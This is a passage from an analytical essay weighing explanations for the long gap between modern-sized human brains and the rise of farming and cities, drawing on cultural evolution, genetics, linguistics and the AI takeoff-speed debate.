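This figure is hard to reconcile with the delay. At 100,000 times the speed of evolution, one 20-year generation of culture would be worth 2 million years of genetic change. People who accumulated knowledge at that rate should have built cities within a few centuries, but their stone tools changed only slowly for most of the next 200,000 years. Either people kept far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, or Pope's updates are a poor measure of progress.

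Pope's scheme allows the share that people kept to have started very low and risen, since culture would merely keep pace with evolution if they kept one part in 1.2 billion. But whatever kept the share low would then be the real explanation for the delay, and Pope does not identify it. One candidate is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's proposal that small populations tend to lose complicated skills.

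### What other animals pass on

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thought Pope had the history wrong. Animals have many ways of passing on what they have gained during their lives. Parents teach their young, or the young copy them. Mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb. Beavers leave dams behind. Such methods have evolved repeatedly because they are so useful, and Kulveit found it hard to believe that an enormous benefit of this kind had gone unused before humans.

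Kulveit gave the example of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex. He argued that this gives monkeys ample means of copying their parents, so a lack of capacity can't be what holds them back. This is weaker evidence than he supposed, because monkeys rarely copy new actions despite having mirror neurons.

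Pope replied that the channels other animals use to pass on knowledge are already full. They give each generation a fixed head start over what its genes alone would provide, whereas human culture can keep growing. Cannell replied that, without symbolic language, none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Until a species passes on more knowledge than it loses through death, its knowledge won't keep accumulating.

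A small model helps to show what is at issue. Let *K* be the useful knowledge that one generation has. The next generation learns a share *r* of it. Each unit of existing knowledge also leads people to discover *b* units of new knowledge, and every generation finds out a further amount *a* for itself. Then

*K*(next) = (*r* + *b*) × *K* + *a*.

If *r* + *b* is less than one, knowledge levels off at *a* / (1 − *r* − *b*). A species with *r* + *b* = 0.5 ends up with twice as much as one generation could discover alone, and a species with 0.9 with ten times as much. This is the fixed head start that Pope described. If *r* + *b* is greater than one, knowledge grows without limit, as in Cannell's chain reaction. Growth is slow just above the threshold. When *r* + *b* is 1.001, a large stock of knowledge takes about 690 generations to double, or nearly 14,000 years.

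Pope and Cannell can therefore accept that many animals pass on knowledge, provided that *r* + *b* is less than one for all of them. The model also allows a delay as long as the real one, but only because we can choose a number close enough to the threshold. It can't explain why humans crossed the threshold when other species didn't, which was Kulveit's main question.

Kulveit suspected that the crucial change was in what people passed on, rather than in their capacity to pass it on. The same telephone line carries far more information once someone plugs a modem into each end, and language might have similarly improved the copying and teaching that already existed. He also imagined a world in which reciting one exact sequence of 128 bits gives a creature magical powers. The creatures could easily pass the sequence on, but it might take a very long time for one of them to stumble on it. If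 human culture began with a similarly lucky discovery, chance could account for some of the delay.

Pope answered that he hadn't set out to explain why humans were exceptional. He thought the gap between the speed of learning and the speed of evolution was necessary for the take-off, and agreed that many other conditions might have been necessary too. Kulveit complained that the argument had become harder to refute and its implications less clear. Kulveit was right, but the weaker version is also more likely to be true.

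Kulveit also made a point that matters for the third premise. People today are unusually good at learning from one another, but this doesn't show that the same talent started human culture, because selection has since had some 10,000 generations to adapt people to living with culture. Similarly, chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but this doesn't show that the difference began with unusually tame wolves. If Kulveit is right, culture may have caused some genetic change during the delay.

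### Learning how to learn from others

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, has a more radical explanation of how humans became so good at passing on knowledge. She argues that the skills people use to learn from each other are themselves products of culture. She thinks children learn imitation (copying the form of someone's movements) and mindreading (working out what other people think and want) from the people around them, much as they learn to read. She calls these learned skills "cognitive gadgets". Most psychologists had assumed that children inherit the capacity for both.

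Some of her evidence concerns newborns. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that newborn babies copy facial expressions, which suggested that the ability is inborn. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested babies repeatedly in a larger study and found no sign of this effect. Other researchers have found that imitation develops slowly through childhood and depends on experiences such as looking in mirrors and being copied by adults. The main evidence on mindreading is that children develop it at different rates depending on how much adults talk to them about thoughts and feelings.

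Heyes also answers the argument that mindreading must be innate because it uses particular areas of the brain and autistic people often find it difficult. Reading also uses particular areas, and dyslexia specifically affects reading, but people have been reading for only about 5,000 years.

This reply shows that a learned skill can look innate, but not that mindreading is learned. The results from newborns don't show this either, because traits that are absent at birth, such as beards, can develop without learning. The evidence about mirrors and conversation is better because it links differences in skill to differences in experience. Even so, a child might need experience to develop an ability that genes have largely prepared. Heyes herself treats language as an open question.

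Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, proposed a history of how these gadgets could have arisen. Jonathan Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Both accept that genetic evolution gave our ancestors larger brains, longer childhoods, and better working memory and self-control, and that babies are born with a tendency to look at faces and listen to voices. But they doubt that genetic evolution then had to add special mechanisms for learning from others.

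Their history begins with a slow process in which a child learns from its mother a good way to find food, eats better as a result, and grows up to have more children, who learn the technique in turn. The technique spreads only as fast as these families grow, about as slowly as a gene. Something like this may be happening in Shark Bay, Australia, where some dolphins wear sponges on their beaks while they search the sea floor for food. Daughters learn this from their mothers, and there is some evidence that mothers who do it have more offspring.

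Birch and Heyes suggest that the same slow process then improved people's choice of teachers. Children first learned from their parents which adults were worth watching. From about 700,000 years ago, they could also learn explicit rules, such as "learn toolmaking from whoever makes the most symmetrical stone tools". Children with such rules could find the best expert in a large group and copy that person closely. A small improvement could now spread because its inventor attracted more learners, without anyone needing to have more children, so knowledge could spread much faster than genes. Finally, groups that were better at imitation and mindreading attracted more families, whose children learned these skills from everyone around them.

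This could strengthen the learning view. If the skills for learning from others took a long time to develop, early people with modern-sized brains might have learned from each other much more slowly than we do, even with the same genes. Knowledge would then have accumulated slowly at first, and Pope's share of one in 10,000 would have been far too high for them.

The dates are less helpful. Birch and Heyes say one possible sign of the faster process is the Levallois technique, in which a toolmaker shapes a stone so that a single blow removes a flake of the planned form. People were using it by about 300,000 years ago. If the technique marks the faster process, that process was already under way when the delay began, and something else must have held it back for most of the time since.

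Renfrew's reasoning about migration also limits this explanation. Children in every known society learn to imitate and read minds, including in populations whose ancestors separated more than 50,000 years ago. These gadgets must be older than the separation, unless several peoples invented them independently. They could have improved afterwards, but their first appearance can't explain why farming came tens of thousands of years later.

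### What a constant brain can explain

If the third premise is true and the innate brain stayed much the same throughout the delay, then the innate brain can't by itself explain why people farmed 10,000 years ago and not 200,000 years ago. A factor that doesn't change can't account for a difference between two dates. Similarly, oxygen doesn't explain why a house burned down one night and not the night before, when there was just as much of it, even though the house couldn't have burned without it.

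The innate brain could be like the oxygen. Finding out whether it was necessary requires comparing brains that differ, ideally in similar surroundings. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned some things sooner than the boy, but she never learned to say a word. Speech is an unfair test because apes have little control over their voices. However, apes since raised with sign language have also fallen far short of human children, so access to human culture is not enough without a human brain.

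Cannell makes the opposite point, that a human child raised by animals would grow up to be merely a clever animal. Both claims can be true. Farming required both a human brain and a human culture, so it makes little sense to ask which of them produced it. If the third premise holds, however, it was culture that changed during the delay.

The argument therefore gives good support to the idea that the knowledge behind farming, cities and writing was learned, but much less to the idea that the brain is a simple or unspecialised learner. The innate brain that stayed the same might have been Cannell's general cortex with a few built-in circuits, or it might equally have had hundreds of specialised modules, including a ready-made grammar, as long as they were all in place before the delay began.

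Cosmides and Tooby rely on a premise much like the third. They hold that too few generations have passed since farming began for new modules to have evolved. Both sides therefore expect the innate brain to have stayed much the same while knowledge grew, so observing this barely favours either one. For example, people with either kind of brain could have gone 300,000 years without algebra. Cannell can say that they eventually learned it with a cortex that can learn almost anything, and Pinker can say that they learned it by extending innate concepts of objects and space.

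## The view that general intelligence came first and took time to show

If the innate brain changed little during the delay, people may have been intelligent enough to farm and build cities long before they did. Thane Ruthenis argues for a strong version of this view.

1. Some abilities are all or nothing.
2. General intelligence, the ability to work out how any environment works and to make plans in it, is one of them.
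3. A mind that has only just acquired general intelligence may be weak in other respects.
4. A mind can therefore have general intelligence for some time before anyone sees the results, as humans did.

Ruthenis mentioned human history only briefly, to illustrate the last step. His main worry was that an AI system might become generally intelligent without its makers noticing.

### The comparison with Turing completeness

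In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis supports the first step with an example from computing. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A pocket calculator that only does arithmetic is not Turing-complete. A longer display would let it handle bigger sums, but it still couldn't play chess. A machine can run a program for chess, arithmetic or any other calculation if it can store instructions, read them back and choose its next step based on what it finds.

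A machine can be general and still be nearly useless. The Manchester Baby, which ran its first program in 1948, had room for only 32 binary numbers of 32 digits each. Apart from its limited memory, it was as general as a modern laptop. Computers became useful over the following decades because engineers added memory and programmers wrote better software.

Ruthenis thinks human thought is general in a similar way. People can form a concept of almost anything and then combine concepts into larger ones. A chess player groups single moves into a strategy, and an economist treats thousands of traders as a market. Strategies and markets follow different rules from individual moves and traders, and people can learn those rules too. When a problem is too big for someone's memory, pen and paper often help. Ruthenis therefore thinks that minds differ in degree in their memory, but in kind in whether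 they can form and use any concept at all.

The comparison shows that some abilities are all or nothing, but it can't show that intelligence is one of them. Even among machines that fall short of Turing completeness, some classes are more powerful than others. For example, some can check whether the brackets in a formula match however deeply they are nested, while simpler ones can't. Animal minds could likewise differ a great deal without any of them being general.

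Another objection, from a commenter on Ruthenis's essay, is that Turing completeness requires very little. A computer with only one kind of instruction can be Turing complete, and so is Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. If general intelligence requires as little, many animals may have had it for millions of years, and people may differ from them mainly in what they have learned from one another.

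Ruthenis answered that a mind must also be able to plan with a new concept as soon as the concept is formed. He imagined someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think. Without playing a game, that person could work out that the centre square is a good place to start, and would easily beat an opponent who moved at random. He thinks an animal has to learn what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time, as when it tastes an unfamiliar fruit and likes it.

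The commenter thought this comparison unfair, because nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal without language, and found it simpler to suppose that animals lack only language and culture. Ruthenis replied that no species could have language and culture without general intelligence, so the two explanations amount to the same thing. That reply makes his view much harder to test, because if having a culture like ours is enough to show general intelligence, no fact about the growth of human culture can count against it.

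Ruthenis did suggest one test. If people lacked a universal ability to understand things, he would expect them to meet animals whose successes they could not explain, and to find much of the universe beyond them. The commenter replied that the universe did baffle people at first, and that they came to understand it by accumulating ideas and instruments. The delay gives the commenter some support, since people with modern-sized brains lived for nearly 300,000 years without knowing what causes a fever. Ruthenis can say that they were always capable of finding out. But then the test has to be about what people could eventually understand, which an observer 100,000 years ago could not have checked.

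### Four reasons for a slow start

Ruthenis gives four reasons why a mind with general intelligence might achieve little. His examples are about people in general, and he doesn't discuss foragers. Each reason can explain the delay only if it applied to people 100,000 years ago and applied much less by the time people began farming.

**Little computation.** The brain may assign only a small part of its capacity to general reasoning. Ruthenis compares this to the way people differ in working memory, which holds the information someone is using at the moment. Skulls can't rule this out, because that part could have increased without the brain growing. But a large increase would probably have required genetic change, and populations that separated more than 50,000 years ago have the same basic abilities today. The increase must have come before they separated, unless it happened independently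 in each population. An increase that early might help explain why ornaments are rare 200,000 years ago, but not why nobody farmed 40,000 years ago.

**Infrequent use.** Ruthenis says that people are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating. This is true of everyone, but over 300,000 years even rare concentration adds up. If only 10,000 adults had been alive at any time, a deliberately low figure, and each had thought hard about something new for one minute a day, together they would have done about 61,000 hours of such thinking a year, or 18 billion hours over the whole period. A modern researcher working 2,000 hours a year would need 9 million years to match that. If so much thought produced so little lasting change, the cause is more likely to be that people kept losing the results or had too little knowledge to build on than that they rarely concentrated.

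**Instincts.** Fear or hunger may override a sensible conclusion reached by general reasoning. A farmer, for example, has to save seed for the next planting even when the family is hungry. But the Levallois technique and the ivory beads from Sunghir also took patience, and both are much older than farming. Farmers presumably had much the same instincts as earlier people, so something else must have helped them save seed. Customs about ownership may have done so, since nobody gains much by storing grain if the neighbours are entitled to eat it.

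**Lack of skill.** Equally intelligent people may differ in how well they direct their own reasoning, which Ruthenis thinks is a skill they need to learn. Of the four reasons, this one fits a long delay most easily, because people can discover a technique of thinking, teach it and improve it over many generations without any genetic change. But the best-known techniques came too late to explain why people began to farm, though they could explain why progress accelerated after the first cities. Writing appeared about 6,000 years after farming, and formal logic and controlled experiments came later still. Foragers may well have invented earlier techniques, such as number words or ways of organising a long story, but spoken techniques leave no direct trace.

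The remedy was probably genetic if people were short of computation, and it was cultural if they were short of skill. Either way, Ruthenis's view explains how people could have had general intelligence during the delay, but he needs one of the rival views to explain when the delay ended.

### Cannell's objection

In an online discussion, Cannell offered Ruthenis two explanations of what makes humans unique. The first was that human abilities come from culture, which became possible once brains were large enough. The second was that genetic changes gave humans a new brain architecture with a "core of generality" that other animals lack. Cannell took Ruthenis's remark about hunter-gatherers as a sign that Ruthenis still favoured the genetic explanation, even though he claimed to accept that brains learn from scratch.

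Ruthenis denied any inconsistency. He had read Byrnes and agreed that the brain learns most of its algorithms from scratch. He thought architecture and data obviously both mattered, and that their exact shares were less important. A machine that discarded its input and generated random numbers would learn nothing, however powerful it was, and an excellent learner that never came across any hint of chemistry would not learn chemistry.

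He then asked Cannell what a universal learning machine learns, and whether someone who masters addition has just memorised a great many sums. A table with every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The method taught in schools needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A child who has learned the method can therefore add numbers that nobody has added before, which a child who had only memorised the table could not do.

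Cannell agreed that most people add in this way, using a small memorised table and a short procedure, and that different brains with different training could learn algorithms that do quite different things. They still disagree about general reasoning. Ruthenis believes that some learners acquire an algorithm for it, which improves their thinking about everything, much as carrying improves addition. Cannell thinks that a universal learner is already as general as anything can be, and that it gains new abilities as it grows and learns more.

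Cannell was wrong to infer a special architecture from the remark about the delay, because someone can believe both that brains learn general reasoning and that its results came late. But Ruthenis's answer weakens his own example. If people have to learn general reasoning, a skull of modern size shows at most that its owner could have learned it. People 300,000 years ago might have had suitable brains but nobody to learn from. General intelligence would then have appeared during the delay, and its late arrival would also need explaining.

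Cannell also repeated his claim that the human brain is essentially a larger primate brain. Another participant challenged this by citing an experiment in which Han and colleagues (2013) transplanted human glial progenitor cells into newborn mice. These cells develop into glia, which support neurons and affect how they communicate. The mice grew up with many human glia in their brains and did better than ordinary mice on several learning tasks.

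Cannell admitted that he would not have predicted this result. He wondered whether the choice of tests had exaggerated it, and suspected that the human cells used more energy, which might outweigh their benefit to a mouse. The experiment counts against the view that size is the only difference that matters. However, it suggests that brains differ in how quickly they learn, and gives no sign of an all-or-nothing capacity.

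### From apes to humans

The argument between Ruthenis and Cannell is part of an older dispute about whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in 2008, and their essays are collected in a book with others by their colleagues. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might quickly become far more capable than everything around it, and he took the evolution of human brains as a precedent. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations spread across many organisations. He gave more weight to people's ability to share what they had discovered, which makes the human case look less like the result of one superior design.

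Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as the new leading defender of gradual progress.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that we can learn little about AI from the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He thought chimpanzees are poor at technology largely because natural selection never favoured skill at it. Selection favoured skills that helped them survive and reproduce, which overlap only partly with those needed for science or for accumulating culture. A few simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things. But natural selection doesn't favour changes for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals,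 who may gain very little from passing on knowledge that helps the group.

When circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, selection could suddenly start to favour them. Their improvement would look abrupt to anyone interested in technology, although selection had been working gradually all along. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to improve more steadily.

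Christiano added that the probability of his explanation limits how much the human case can teach us. The reasoning takes only a few steps. Let *E* be the jump from apes to humans, *H*₁ the hypothesis that intelligence has a sharp threshold, and *H*₂ the hypothesis that it improves steadily under steady pressure. If *H*₂ is true, suppose there is a probability *p* that selection changed direction as Christiano describes, and that this would have produced the jump. Then P(*E* | *H*₂) is at least *p*. Since P(*E* | *H*₁) can't be more than one,

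P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂) ≤ 1 / *p*.

The jump can at most double the odds in favour of a threshold if *p* is 0.5, but could multiply them by 20 if *p* is 0.05.

Yudkowsky rejected the argument in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought that explanations devised to excuse awkward evidence are often improbable, which amounts to saying that *p* is small. He also inferred from the human case that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can produce a mind that works in a huge number of new areas. His reasons were that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that it shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet those brains turned out to be able to build a nuclear power plant.

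His explanation of the delay is close to Ruthenis's point about skill. People needed new mental techniques before they could build a power plant, but not new brain structures. Such techniques could spread very quickly by evolutionary standards because they didn't depend on genetic change. A delay of 300,000 years is short compared with the six or seven million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but very long compared with the few thousand years between the first farms and the first cities. Calling the spread of these techniques fast therefore doesn't explain why civilisation took so long to appear.

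Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that a small change to an ape could have had enormous consequences. They disagree about whether the change produced a general reasoner or an animal that was better at accumulating culture, and about how much we can infer about AI from the human case.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Ngo (2020) gave even odds that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He then assigned probabilities to three possible main reasons why they had not already evolved such skills: advanced cultural skills are of little use to an animal without other human abilities (40 percent), selection did not reward them directly (45 percent), or they are too complicated (15 percent). He called these numbers very rough.

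Ngo agreed with Christiano that culture is hard to select for, because a speaker needs a listener who has some reason to trust them. But other kinds of cooperation have evolved despite similar obstacles, often beginning among relatives. Selection can also reward a parent who teaches a child a better way to find food. Christiano's explanation is plausible, but if culture was so valuable, it is hard to be confident that selection failed to favour it for so long.

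### A threshold in the mind or in culture

A threshold in culture would produce much the same history as a threshold in the mind. Drawing on research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, Ngo noted that small improvements in copying can greatly increase how long a skill survives. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for ten generations on average. At 95 percent it lasts for 20, and at 99 percent for 100. The longer skills last, the more time people have to combine them. Culture would change little for a long time and then grow rapidly, even if copying had improved gradually and nobody had become better at reasoning.

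Christiano's limit on the evidence applies here too. If a cultural threshold had a 30 percent chance of producing a delay about as long as the real one, the delay could multiply the odds in favour of any rival view by at most 3.3, and only if that view made such a delay certain. Ruthenis's view leaves it far from certain. He says only that acquiring general intelligence would "slightly precede" showing it, and doesn't say by how long.

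He expects general intelligence in AI to be fairly powerful from the start. He considered a weak beginning because it was the more hopeful possibility, and argued that alignment would be difficult even then. If modern brain size did bring general intelligence, the delay before civilisation is a reason to take a weak beginning more seriously than he does, although an AI system might skip the delay for reasons that don't apply to people.

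Brain size is also a poor guide to when our ancestors might have crossed a mental threshold, since brains of roughly modern size are older than *Homo sapiens*. The same delay is consistent with general intelligence appearing 600,000 years ago in an ancestor, 300,000 years ago with the first *Homo sapiens*, or 100,000 years ago, long after brains had stopped getting larger. Because the theory fits all of these dates, its fit with the one Ruthenis chose gives it very little support.

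Biologists usually test explanations of this kind by comparing many species to see whether the suspected cause and its effect have evolved together several times. Stout and Hecht (2017) point out that such methods are poorly suited to human culture, because it has arisen only once. Humans differ from other apes in their brains, hands, language and length of childhood, among many other things, and a single case can't show which of these differences was decisive.

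Better evidence for Ruthenis's view would be a fairly short period in which people began to solve many unfamiliar kinds of problem, with no sign that they had first become better at copying one another. Farming, cities and writing can't be that evidence, because they appeared tens of thousands of years after the ancestors of today's populations had separated.

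## The view that innate changes continued after the brain reached its modern size

Cannell and Ruthenis both measure the delay from when brains reached their modern size. Other researchers think this is too early. Fossil skulls show how large a brain was but very little about how it was wired, so natural selection could have kept changing the brain for much of the next 300,000 years. If it did, part of the delay was the time modern minds took to evolve, and a child born 250,000 years ago might have struggled in a modern school.

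Brain size is a poor guide to ability. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of living people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. The delay was also long enough for selection to make many innate changes common. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, became common in northern Europe within a few thousand years.

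Supporters of this view disagree about what changed and when. Richard Klein proposed a decisive mutation about 50,000 years ago. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky prefer an earlier change that made grammar possible. Ian Tattersall thinks the brain changed when our species first appeared, and that people discovered much later what it could do.

### Klein's late mutation

Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, argued from a mismatch between bones and artefacts. People in Africa 100,000 years ago looked much like people today but, as he read the evidence, left behind artefacts much like those of Neanderthals. After about 50,000 years ago, people regularly made art and ornaments, their tools changed faster and varied more from place to place, and they spread across Europe and Asia, where they replaced the Neanderthals. Because their skeletons had hardly changed, Klein inferred that their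 brains had become organised differently. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*, a commentary in the journal *Science*, quotes his claim that a single genetic change produced "the uniquely modern ability to adapt" to a great range of conditions.

Many archaeologists now deny that behaviour changed so suddenly. Klein accepted that fossils could not test his idea, because a change in wiring need not leave a mark on a skull. Geneticists have had more success testing it.

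For a few years, the gene FOXP2 looked like a good candidate for such a change. People with a damaged copy have severe difficulty with speech, and in 2002 Enard and colleagues estimated that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years. Then geneticists found the same version in Neanderthals, so it is probably much older. Atkinson and colleagues (2018) later compared the gene in more varied populations and found no sign of recent selection on it.

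A broader test is to look for any mutation that spread to everyone at about the right time. When a useful mutation spreads, the DNA around it spreads too, so everyone should have inherited that stretch of DNA from one fairly recent person. In *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018), the geneticist David Reich reported that his group had compared genomes from many populations and found no convincing case of a stretch that everyone had inherited from an ancestor within the last 100,000 years. The search could not cover the whole genome, but it leaves few places where Klein's mutation could be.

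Reich thought a different kind of genetic change was still possible. Most traits depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect. If new conditions favoured some ability, many existing variants could each have become slightly more common, without any spreading to everyone. Such a change would be much harder to detect than the one Klein proposed, and it would probably have taken longer.

*Culture, genes, and the human revolution* also raises the question of whether genetic changes caused cultural ones or followed them. Milk is the standard example of genes following culture. The mutations that help adults digest milk became common after people began keeping cattle and goats, because they then had milk to drink. Kulveit suggested that people's talent for learning from one another may likewise have improved because they already had a culture to learn. A genetic change that coincided with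 new behaviour would therefore not show which came first.

### Merge

Berwick, a computer scientist, and Chomsky, a linguist, are more specific about what changed. They think the core of human language is a single operation called Merge, which forms a set from two items. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), an essay that Berwick and Chomsky helped to write, gives an example. Merge combines "the" and "apples" to form {the, apples}, then combines this set with "ate" to form {ate, {the, apples}}. It can continue in this way without limit, which is what linguists mean when they call language recursive.

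Merge would also explain why a word in human languages can be pronounced in one position but understood in another. In "guess what boys eat", "what" comes at the start of the question, but we understand it as the thing eaten, which normally comes after the verb. Merge can produce this without an additional rule, by taking "what" from inside {boys, {eat, what}} and combining it with the whole set. The result contains "what" twice, and the speaker pronounces only the first.

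If language depends on something so simple, it could have appeared quickly. Our ancestors could already hear the differences between speech sounds, and they may already have had many of the concepts that words express. Bolhuis and colleagues think language appeared after our species did, because the earliest objects they accept as symbolic are about 100,000 years old. They also point out that healthy children can learn any language, whatever their ancestry, and take this as a sign that the capacity hasn't changed much since it appeared.

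The point about children is a good one, but it implies only that the capacity is older than the separation of living populations. It doesn't show that the capacity came from a single change or came quickly. The date is also doubtful, because people can speak for a very long time without making beads that survive.

### The odds against a single large mutation

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky argued that a single mutation gave one person Merge, and that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. They also held that language first helped people to think and only later to communicate, which would explain how the mutation could benefit the first person who had it, before anyone else shared it.

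De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) accepted most of these assumptions in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* and calculated their consequences. They considered an effective population of at most about 15,000 people over about 100,000 years. Effective population is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would evolve in the same way, and it is usually smaller than the number of people alive.

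They split the problem into two parts: how often a mutation of a given benefit arises, and how likely it is to spread once it has. Let *s* be the advantage of a mutation, so that someone with *s* = 0.1 has 10 percent more surviving children on average than someone without it. Under their assumptions, the share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is

e^(−30*s*),

and the probability that one such mutation eventually spreads to everybody is roughly

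1 − e^(−2*s* / (2 + *s*)).

| Advantage | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading to everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 22 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 100 percent | about 1 in 10 trillion | 49 percent |

A mutation that doubles the number of surviving children is thus about five times as likely to spread as one that increases it by 10 percent, but it is hundreds of billions of times less likely to arise. De Boer and colleagues then simulated populations that reach the same total benefit in several steps. By their figures, the average successful mutation adds about 6.5 percent, so roughly 16 of them add up to 100 percent. Several can spread at the same time, which removes Berwick and Chomsky's reason for thinking there could have been only one.

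The exact odds aren't reliable. The number 30 comes from a small set of measurements on viruses, and nobody knows how well it applies to people. De Boer and colleagues chose a value slightly more favourable to large mutations than the virus data suggested, but estimating the odds of such rare events from a small sample is still guesswork.

Berwick and Chomsky could also accept the calculation and still attribute Merge to a single mutation, if they dropped the claim that its advantage was enormous. If Merge at first gave its owner only 5 percent more surviving children, perhaps because there were few words to combine, a suitable mutation need not have been rare. It would have had about a one in 20 chance of spreading, and would have taken something like 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, to reach most of a population of 10,000. So the calculation rules out a single mutation with a very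 large benefit much more firmly than it rules out a single mutation in general.

The remaining argument for a single change is that Merge can't exist in part, because a mind either can combine two items into a set or can't. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this the "no half-Merge" argument and regard it as a fallacy. An operation that is simple to describe may need complicated machinery. Even if Merge appeared all at once, the last mutation it needed could have been one of many, most of which had spread earlier for other reasons.

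### Tattersall's unused capacity

Tattersall thinks the genetic reorganisation that gave *Homo sapiens* its distinctive skeleton also changed the brain, giving people the potential to think in symbols. He thinks they used this potential only after a cultural stimulus, most likely the invention of language, so his explanation doesn't require a late mutation.

Evidence from earlier species gives him some support. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, he notes that toolmakers began to produce handaxes more than 1.6 million years ago, and that for a long time afterwards they refined the handaxes but left very little sign of other new ideas. If biological and technological change often happened at different times, a gap between a new brain and new behaviour would not be unusual.

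A capacity can exist before anyone has the means to use it. In Nicaragua in the 1970s and 1980s, deaf children who had grown up without a full language came together in new schools and created a sign language within a few years. They already had the capacity but needed one another to use it. Their case doesn't show that a whole species could go 100,000 years without language, because children today descend from thousands of generations of speakers, and selection may have made them much better at language.

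Bolhuis and colleagues present both Tattersall's account and Berwick and Chomsky's in the same essay, but the two are hard to reconcile. If Merge came from a genetic change about 100,000 years ago, it wasn't a cultural discovery of an older potential. If the capacity for Merge instead came with the species, it is far older than the beads, and their late appearance is no evidence that the change was recent.

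Tattersall is closer to Ruthenis than to Klein, since he thinks the innate change came first and its results took time to appear. Like Ruthenis, he doesn't adequately explain why people took so long. The average person may have lived within reach of only a few hundred others, and language may have had to be invented many times before it lasted. But nothing in his account predicts a delay of 100,000 years rather than 1,000.

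### A rounder brain

Skull shape is the best physical evidence that something changed after brains reached their modern size. The inside of the braincase is nearly round in present-day people, but longer and lower in Neanderthals and earlier species.

For *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz scanned 20 fossil skulls of *Homo sapiens* and made digital casts of the space inside each. They marked hundreds of corresponding points on these casts and on casts from 89 present-day people, 10 Neanderthals and some members of older human species. A computer then moved, turned and scaled the casts until the points matched as closely as possible. The remaining differences were in shape, not size.

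The braincases from Jebel Irhoud are as large as modern ones but longer. Later skulls are generally rounder, and only those younger than about 35,000 years fall within the present-day range. Neubauer and his colleagues concluded that the modern shape emerged gradually and was complete sometime between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

There are few fossils from the most interesting part of this period. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the skulls are 115,000 to 120,000 years old and the later ones are no older than about 36,000. The sample therefore contains nothing from the 80,000 years in between. The early, middle and late groups of skulls show a trend, but they can't show whether the last stage was gradual or happened within a few thousand years.

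Two regions account for most of the rounding. The parietal lobes, at the upper back of the brain, help people plan movements, use tools and judge where things are. The cerebellum, beneath them, coordinates movement and has some role in language and social understanding. In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, Neubauer writes that babies today are born with fairly long braincases, which become round within a few months, while the brain is forming many of its connections. He thinks evolution probably changed this early stage of development, and that the change matters for behaviour.

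### Why shape does not establish function

Neubauer warns that casts show nothing about the brain's internal organisation, and that a change in shape does not necessarily mean a change in function. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the research, *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), goes beyond the measurements. They show a recent change in shape, and the change in organisation is inferred from it.

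The face could have caused the change instead. It grows from the same structure as the braincase, and a large face can stretch the base of the skull and lengthen the space behind it. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, tested this by looking at children. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, but the face keeps growing until adulthood. If early people had differently shaped brains, their children's braincases should already differ from modern children's by that age. If the face was responsible, most of the difference should appear later.

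Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the skulls of a child and an adult from Herto, both about 160,000 years old, and compared them with other skulls, including those of children and adults from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel. The fossil children's braincases were at the edge of the modern range for children but did not differ significantly from those of modern children (*p* = 0.36). The adults' braincases clearly differed from those of modern adults (*p* = 0.002). Across the whole sample, which included other species, the size of the face relative to the braincase accounted for 46 percent of the variation in shape. They concluded that the brain itself had changed little, and that softer food or lower oxygen needs might have led to smaller faces and rounder braincases.

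The test included only three fossil children, so even a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The adults from Herto and Qafzeh also still fell outside the modern range after the researchers allowed for relative face size, so face size doesn't explain the whole difference.

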